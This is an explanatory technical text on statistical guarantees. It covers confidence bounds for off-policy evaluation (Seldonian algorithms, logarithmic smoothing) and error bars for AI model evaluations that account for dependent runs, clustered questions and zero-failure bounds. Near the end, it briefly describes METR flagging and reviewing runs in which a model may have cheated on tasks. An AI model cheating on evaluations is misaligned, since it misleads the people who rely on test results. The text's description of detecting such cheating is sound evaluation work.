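A certificate is most useful as part of the algorithm that proposes the policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh gave an algorithm that has at most a $\delta$ chance of returning a policy that performs below a level the user chooses. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) extended this idea to other definitions of undesirable behaviour in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call an algorithm Seldonian if it has at most a $\delta$ chance of returning a solution that violates the user's limit.

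Their algorithms split the data in two. They use the first part to pick one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. They use the second part only for the test, which computes a confidence bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". Because the algorithm doesn't use the test data to choose the candidate, the winner's curse does not affect the test. A user who responds to a failure by testing another candidate on the same data loses this protection, unless they divide $\delta$ among the tests.

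"No solution found" counts as a success under the guarantee. If an algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$ returns a policy for only one data set in ten, up to half of the policies it returns could be harmful and the guarantee would still hold.

In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the algorithm adjusted a rule for insulin doses before meals, with the requirement that low blood sugar not become more common. In 200 trials, it never returned a rule that violated this requirement, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar.

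However, the paper's supplement calls the reinforcement-learning version quasi-Seldonian, meaning that it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as a normal approximation. Heavy-tailed weights make that approximation risky, so it matters how the user defines harm. The paper suggests one definition that scores a trajectory −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to every score does not change the condition, which compares two expected scores. But it turns the rare, heavily weighted values from large negative numbers into zeros, which makes a capped lower bound safe.

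### Shrinking large weights smoothly

A hard cap treats a weighted return of $2c$ and one of $1000c$ alike. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace it with a logarithm, and their bound has a short proof. For independent weighted returns and any fixed $\lambda > 0$, the expected value of $\prod_i(1+\lambda X_i)$ is $(1+\lambda\mu)^n$. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds $(1+\lambda\mu)^n/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $\mu$ gives

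$$\mu \ge \frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln(1+\lambda X_i)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)-1\right].$$

The bound holds even if the weights have infinite variance. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks large values more but reduces the margin added for confidence. Sakhi and colleagues used $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$ in their evaluation experiments. In an experiment with single-step decisions, their bound differed from the true value by 36 percent with 256 samples and 3.5 percent with 16,384. An empirical Bernstein bound with clipped weights differed by 92 and 14 percent, respectively, at those sample sizes. In 110 policy-selection problems, their method never chose a policy worse than the old one, but selecting by the plain weighted average sometimes did.

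Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, transform the weights themselves. The simplest version replaces $w$ with $w/(1-\lambda+\lambda w)$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. If the analyst knows the mean squared weight $I$ and sets $\lambda$ accordingly, the error for returns between 0 and 1 is at most

$$\frac73\sqrt{\frac{2I\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

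in either direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for each, once $n$ is large enough. The extended version, *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* (2025), proves that plain weights can't achieve this logarithmic dependence on $\delta$, and neither can self-normalized weights, which divide by the sum of the weights.

The next table applies these bounds to the 20-step example for the case where the new policy always earns a return of 1. It shows the lower bound to expect at 95 percent confidence.

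| Method | 100,000 trajectories | 1,000,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Capped returns, best threshold | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, best $\lambda$ | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Transformed weights of Metelli and colleagues | below 0 | 0.05 |

The best $\lambda$ is 0.0003 for the smaller log and 0.00004 for the larger. An analyst can search for it on held-out data, as with the threshold. The last row is so low because the theorem has a large constant and includes an allowance for bias that is mostly unnecessary for a lower bound on nonnegative returns.

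No estimator can remove the error's dependence on the weights. Metelli and colleagues show that for any estimator, there is a problem with mean squared weight $I$ and results no larger than 1 in size on which it errs by at least $\sqrt{I\ln(1/\delta)/(6n)}$ with probability at least $\delta$. For $I = 20{,}000$ and a million trajectories, this error is 0.10 at $\delta = 0.05$. In the proof, the new policy often reaches an outcome that the old policy almost never reached, so the log may not contain it.

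Sometimes the rewards are heavy-tailed too. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) allows unbounded rewards and assumes only a moment bound on the weighted reward. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) uses median-of-means, but its error bound grows with the largest weight.

### Logs from a policy that was still learning

Many logs come from a system that updated its policy while collecting data. Its later actions depend on earlier results, so the trajectories are not independent. *Confidence Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation from Dependent Samples via Bandit Algorithm* (2020) points out that standard methods don't apply in this case. The theorem of Thomas and colleagues doesn't either, because it assumes independence.

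The proof of logarithmic smoothing extends easily, although Sakhi and colleagues state it only for independent, identically distributed data. Consider

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^t\frac{1+\lambda X_i}{1+\lambda\mu}.$$

This is a nonnegative supermartingale if the expected value of each $X_i$, given the past, is at most $\mu$. This condition holds if each new user arrives independently of the past and each weight uses the probabilities with which the system chose its actions at the time. Ville's inequality then makes the bound valid after every trajectory.

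*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) proposes this kind of monitoring for what it calls gated deployment. The old policy collects data, and the operator can deploy the new one once its confidence sequence shows that it is better. That paper assumes a fixed old policy, while *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) allows one that is learning. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) extends such monitoring to finding the best policy from a log whose collection the analyst does not control. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) adapts the smoothing method to retraining on all past data as new batches arrive.

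Other methods assume that the learning system eventually settles on fixed probabilities for choosing each action. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) calls such estimators brittle, because experiments often end before or soon after that happens. Convergence can also produce large weights. If the system ends up choosing an action only 1 percent of the time, the weight for a new policy that always chooses it is multiplied by 100 at every step where the system took that action.

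Recorded probabilities also make it possible to remove a bias that a wider margin can't fix. In an earlier example, an engineer used a candidate setting only after positive readings, which biased the estimate. Suppose the engineer instead uses the candidate with probability 0.9 after a positive reading and 0.1 after a negative one. Dividing each of the candidate's readings by the probability of using it then makes the average error zero. This correction doesn't work for the original rule, because the candidate had no chance of being used after a negative reading. Under the new rule, the readings are still correlated, so the supermartingale argument doesn't apply, and the engineer would need gaps or another method for dependent noise.

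### Several trajectories from the same user

A website's log often contains many visits by the same person, whose tastes affect all of them. If users are independent of one another, the analyst can average each user's weighted returns and treat the average as a single value. The bounds for independent nonnegative values then apply, with the number of users in place of the number of trajectories. (The estimate then gives every user the same influence, however often they visit.)

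This loosens the bound only a little when the weights are heavy-tailed. Suppose a user's visits are independent given the user's tastes. The covariance between two weighted returns from the same user then equals the variance of the users' true values, which is at most 1/4 because those values lie between 0 and 1. In the 20-step example, the variance of one weighted return is about 20,000, so the correlation is below 1 in 70,000. With a million trajectories from 100,000 users, logarithmic smoothing still gives a lower bound of about 0.78 if $\lambda$ is ten times as large as before.

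The mean squared weight is much larger if one visit affects the next, for example because users tire of an advertisement. The log then shows how users behave after earlier visits under the old policy, and reweighting only the current visit doesn't correct for that. The analyst has to treat the user's entire history as one trajectory. For ten visits of 20 steps each, this raises the mean squared weight from 20,000 for a single visit to about $10^{43}$ for all 200 steps.

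If all users share a condition, such as a holiday season, averaging by user doesn't help either. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* allows users' characteristics to drift and depend on one another over time, but its intervals then describe the new policy's value over the logged period. An analyst can't use a log from December to certify how the policy will perform in March without another reason to think users will respond the same way.

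## How should error bars on AI model evaluations account for dependent runs?

An evaluation of an AI model may include ten thousand graded answers about only a few hundred texts. A model that misreads a text will probably get several questions about it wrong, so answers about the same text are correlated. The usual error bar is calculated as if every answer were independent, so it can make a test look far more conclusive than it is.

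Besides asking related questions, evaluators often give a model the same prompt many times. This also makes the runs dependent, because a prompt that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. The runs may also share a grader, which Anthropic defines as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task.) If the grader can't detect one kind of dangerous answer, it will miss that kind in every run.

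A shared software setup has a similar effect. In Anthropic's infrastructure tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, one model scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits. The effect of the setup is in addition to the 1 to 2 points of sampling error that the usual intervals allow for.

A formula for error bars can account for questions about the same text and for repeated prompts, because the data contain many texts and many prompts to compare. If a shared grader or setup shifts all the scores, only a different grader or setup could reveal the shift.

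### The clustered standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The true score is the model's average over that population. A cluster is a group of related questions, such as all those about one text. If the clusters are independent, the variance of the total score is the sum of the variances of the cluster totals, and the squared deviation of each total estimates its variance. For $n$ questions with average score $\bar s$, where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, the clustered standard error is

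$$\text{SE} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose a model answers four questions about each of five texts and gets 12 of the 20 right. At the average score of 0.6, we would expect 2.4 correct answers per text.

| Text | Correct answers out of 4 | Deviation from 2.4 | Squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| B | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
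| D | 1 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| E | 0 | −2.4 | 5.76 |

The squared deviations add up to 13.2, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{13.2}/20$, or 18 percentage points. The usual formula, $\sqrt{0.6\cdot0.4/20}$, gives 11 points.

The formula makes no assumption about how answers within a cluster are related. If they are unrelated, it gives roughly the usual standard error, and if they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. Miller computed both the usual and the clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text, and MGSM contains the same maths problems in several languages.

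| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP's effective sample size is therefore only about 1,000 questions, and MGSM's is about 700.

### Repeating the same questions

Miller's framework also shows how much an evaluator gains from repeated attempts. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of success on question $i$, and suppose it attempts each of $n$ independent questions $K$ times. The variance of the average score is

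$$\frac1n\left(\operatorname{Var}(x_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right).$$

More attempts per question reduce only the second term. The first term reflects the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making four attempts per question instead of one halves the variance, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

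Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise between attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and settings ten times on all the tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this range is not universal, so evaluators need to measure the spread on their own tests.

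One of the agents solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the tasks are an independent random sample, a single run has a standard error of 2.1 points, and averaging ten runs reduces it only to 1.6. Dividing the standard deviation between runs by $\sqrt{10}$ gives 0.5 points, and treating all 5,000 attempts as independent gives 0.7, both of which are too small.

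Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises published intervals based only on the spread between runs. Such an interval is correct only if the evaluator cares just about the questions in the test, but a safety claim nearly always concerns prompts that the test didn't include.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, does not reliably remove the noise between attempts. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, repeated runs at temperature zero still varied about as much as runs at higher temperatures. One agent's average also fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, so the test no longer measured the same behaviour. Miller shows that a lower temperature can also increase the error that repeats can't remove. If the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a lower temperature rounds each one to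 0 or 1, the variance between questions triples.

Repeats are more valuable for comparing two models on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty largely cancel. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest statistically significant difference is 11 points when the evaluator ignores the pairing and uses single attempts. Pairing the answers and averaging repeated attempts reduces it to 2 to 4 points. Wang does not correct for clusters, but evaluators can do so by applying Miller's formula to the score differences.

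### Small tests and few clusters

Miller's intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, which assumes the average is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that such intervals performed poorly. With 100 independent questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time contained it 92.5 percent of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width, as in the crash example. The clustered version also failed on small data sets.

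For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and they consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. Their coverage figures are averages over many possible success rates, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold at every true rate. Suppose a model never fails in 100 independent runs. The one-sided 95 percent Wilson limit on its failure rate is 2.6 percent. But a model with a true failure rate slightly above that would have a 7 percent chance of completing 100 runs without failing, which exceeds the 5 percent allowed by the guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson limit is 3.0 percent, and it is valid at every true rate.

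For clustered questions, they propose a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. It was the only method they tested that had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

Another solution is to learn from earlier data how similar the questions in a cluster are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied.

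| Templates | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval had almost the same width in every row. Resampling whole templates works better, but ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu therefore estimated the correlation between variants of a template from 15 other source questions, which gave a median of $\rho = 0.74$. With ten variants per template, the usual interval has to be $\sqrt{1+9\cdot0.74}$, or 2.8, times as wide. This correction restored coverage to 93 to 98 percent when the problems came from 50 or fewer templates.

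The correction was less reliable when estimating the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76 percent. This is a concern for safety tests because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request many times.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software repositories, and Qiu found a median correlation of 0.034 between tasks from the same repository. If an evaluator generalizes to other repositories, that correlation raises the standard error of a single run from 2.1 points to at least 3.3.

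### When no run fails

If the true failure rate is $p$, a safety evaluation of $n$ independent runs records no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. When no failures are observed, setting this probability equal to $\delta$ gives an upper bound on $p$ of $1-\delta^{1/n}$ at confidence level $1-\delta$. For 3,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.1 percent.

If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, and each prompt always gives the same outcome, there are only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5 percent.

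Most cases lie in between. The beta-binomial model gives each prompt its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$. The correlation $\rho$ between two runs of the same prompt determines how much these probabilities vary. With $s = (1-\rho)/\rho$, the chance that $m$ runs of one prompt all go well is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{ps}{s+j}\right).$$

The bound is the value of $p$ at which this expression, raised to the power of the number of prompts, equals $\delta$. The table gives the 95 percent upper bounds for 3,000 runs without a failure.

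| Correlation $\rho$ within a prompt | 30 prompts, 100 runs each | 300 prompts, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.44% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| 0.9 | 6.3% | 0.77% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.99% |

An evaluator can't tell which row applies from a record without failures, and has to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the model that sometimes failed. The Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues averages over a prior distribution for $\rho$ instead of using a single value. With their prior, the limit for 30 prompts is about 5 percent, but another prior would give a very different number.

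The bound can be wrong even with a correct $\rho$ if the beta distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose 9.5 percent of prompts fail 11 percent of the time and the others never fail. The correlation is again about 0.1, but the bound for 30 prompts is 1.0 percent instead of 0.44 percent.

The last row of the table doesn't depend on the shape. The chance that every run of a prompt goes well is no higher than the chance that a single run does, so the chance of a clean record on 30 prompts is at most $(1-p)^{30}$. An evaluator who knows nothing about the correlation should therefore report the 9.5 percent bound. All of the bounds in the table require the prompts to be an independent random sample from the kind of use the claim covers.

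### How METR resamples its tasks

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, summarises a model's ability as its 50 percent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length.

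METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new task suite. It samples task families at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, then samples tasks within each chosen family and attempts at each chosen task in the same way. It refits the curve to this sample and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval.

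Resampling only the attempts would miss most of the uncertainty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, the correlation between attempts at the same task is about two-thirds. Six attempts are then worth about 1.4 independent ones. In March, METR tried an alternative curve that allows for this correlation, but assumed it was only 0.1.

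In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January, METR (2026) gave these horizons:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

(In March, METR corrected an error in the curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.)

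The intervals are wide for the strongest models partly because the suite contains few long tasks. Only 31 tasks in the January version take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The previous version had 14 such tasks. From that version to the January one, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

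A few tasks can also change the estimate itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of almost 12 hours, but leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a group of five machine-learning tasks. Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

The bootstrap doesn't cover every source of error. It treats the human times as exact, although METR estimates that one person's time can easily be off by a factor of two or three. It also can't show the effect of a software setup that all the runs share. When METR switched to new evaluation software, it ran five models under both systems and compared their scores task by task. Two scored significantly higher under the old software.

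A 50 percent horizon gives little information about rare failures. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The zero-failure bound gives the same number, because 300 independent trials without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1 percent. The share of broken or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent, or even a perfect model would appear to fail too often.

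### Making runs more independent

A larger budget should usually go toward more distinct prompts. In the zero-failure table, 300 prompts with ten runs each give a bound of at most 0.99 percent, and 3,000 different prompts would give 0.1 percent without any assumption about $\rho$. The new prompts must also come from new sources. In Qiu's maths test, going from five to ten variants per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2 percent.

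Randomising the order of the runs guards against disturbances that change over time. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they didn't measure the effect formally. If an evaluator tests one model in the morning and another at night, the effect of the time of day can look like a difference between the models. A random order spreads that effect over both. Both models' average scores can still be too high or too low, so Anthropic also recommends running tests at several times and on several days.

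Each run should start in a fresh copy of the test environment, without files or open connections from other runs. If runs can share what they learn, they may all succeed or fail for the same reason, and an evaluator may have to count the whole group as one observation.

A second grader can reveal failures that the first one misses. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate after 3,000 independent runs with no recorded failure is 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The evaluator can estimate the share of failures a grader catches by giving it answers that people have identified as failures, and the uncertainty of that estimate counts towards $\delta$. Two graders built on the same model may miss the same failures, so combining different methods is better. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the model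 may have cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs.

Finally, the evaluator can divide the runs into batches with different machines, days and graders. If each batch also has its own prompts, its average score contains a fresh draw of every kind of noise, and the evaluator can treat the batch averages as independent readings. With ten batches, a 95 percent interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. (Checking the result after every batch would require a confidence sequence, such as the Catoni-style one.)

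If the batches repeat the same questions, we can check whether a batch has an offset of its own. Wang describes two ways to estimate the noise between repeated runs. One uses the spread of the total scores, and the other adds up the variation on each question. The second is far more precise, but it assumes that errors on different questions are independent. If the totals vary much more than the second estimate implies, something has shifted whole batches. For the agent with an expected standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten batch averages with a standard deviation above 2.1 points would be evidence of such a shift at the 5 percent level. This comparison can't detect an error common to all the batches, so at least some of them need a different grader and a different setup.
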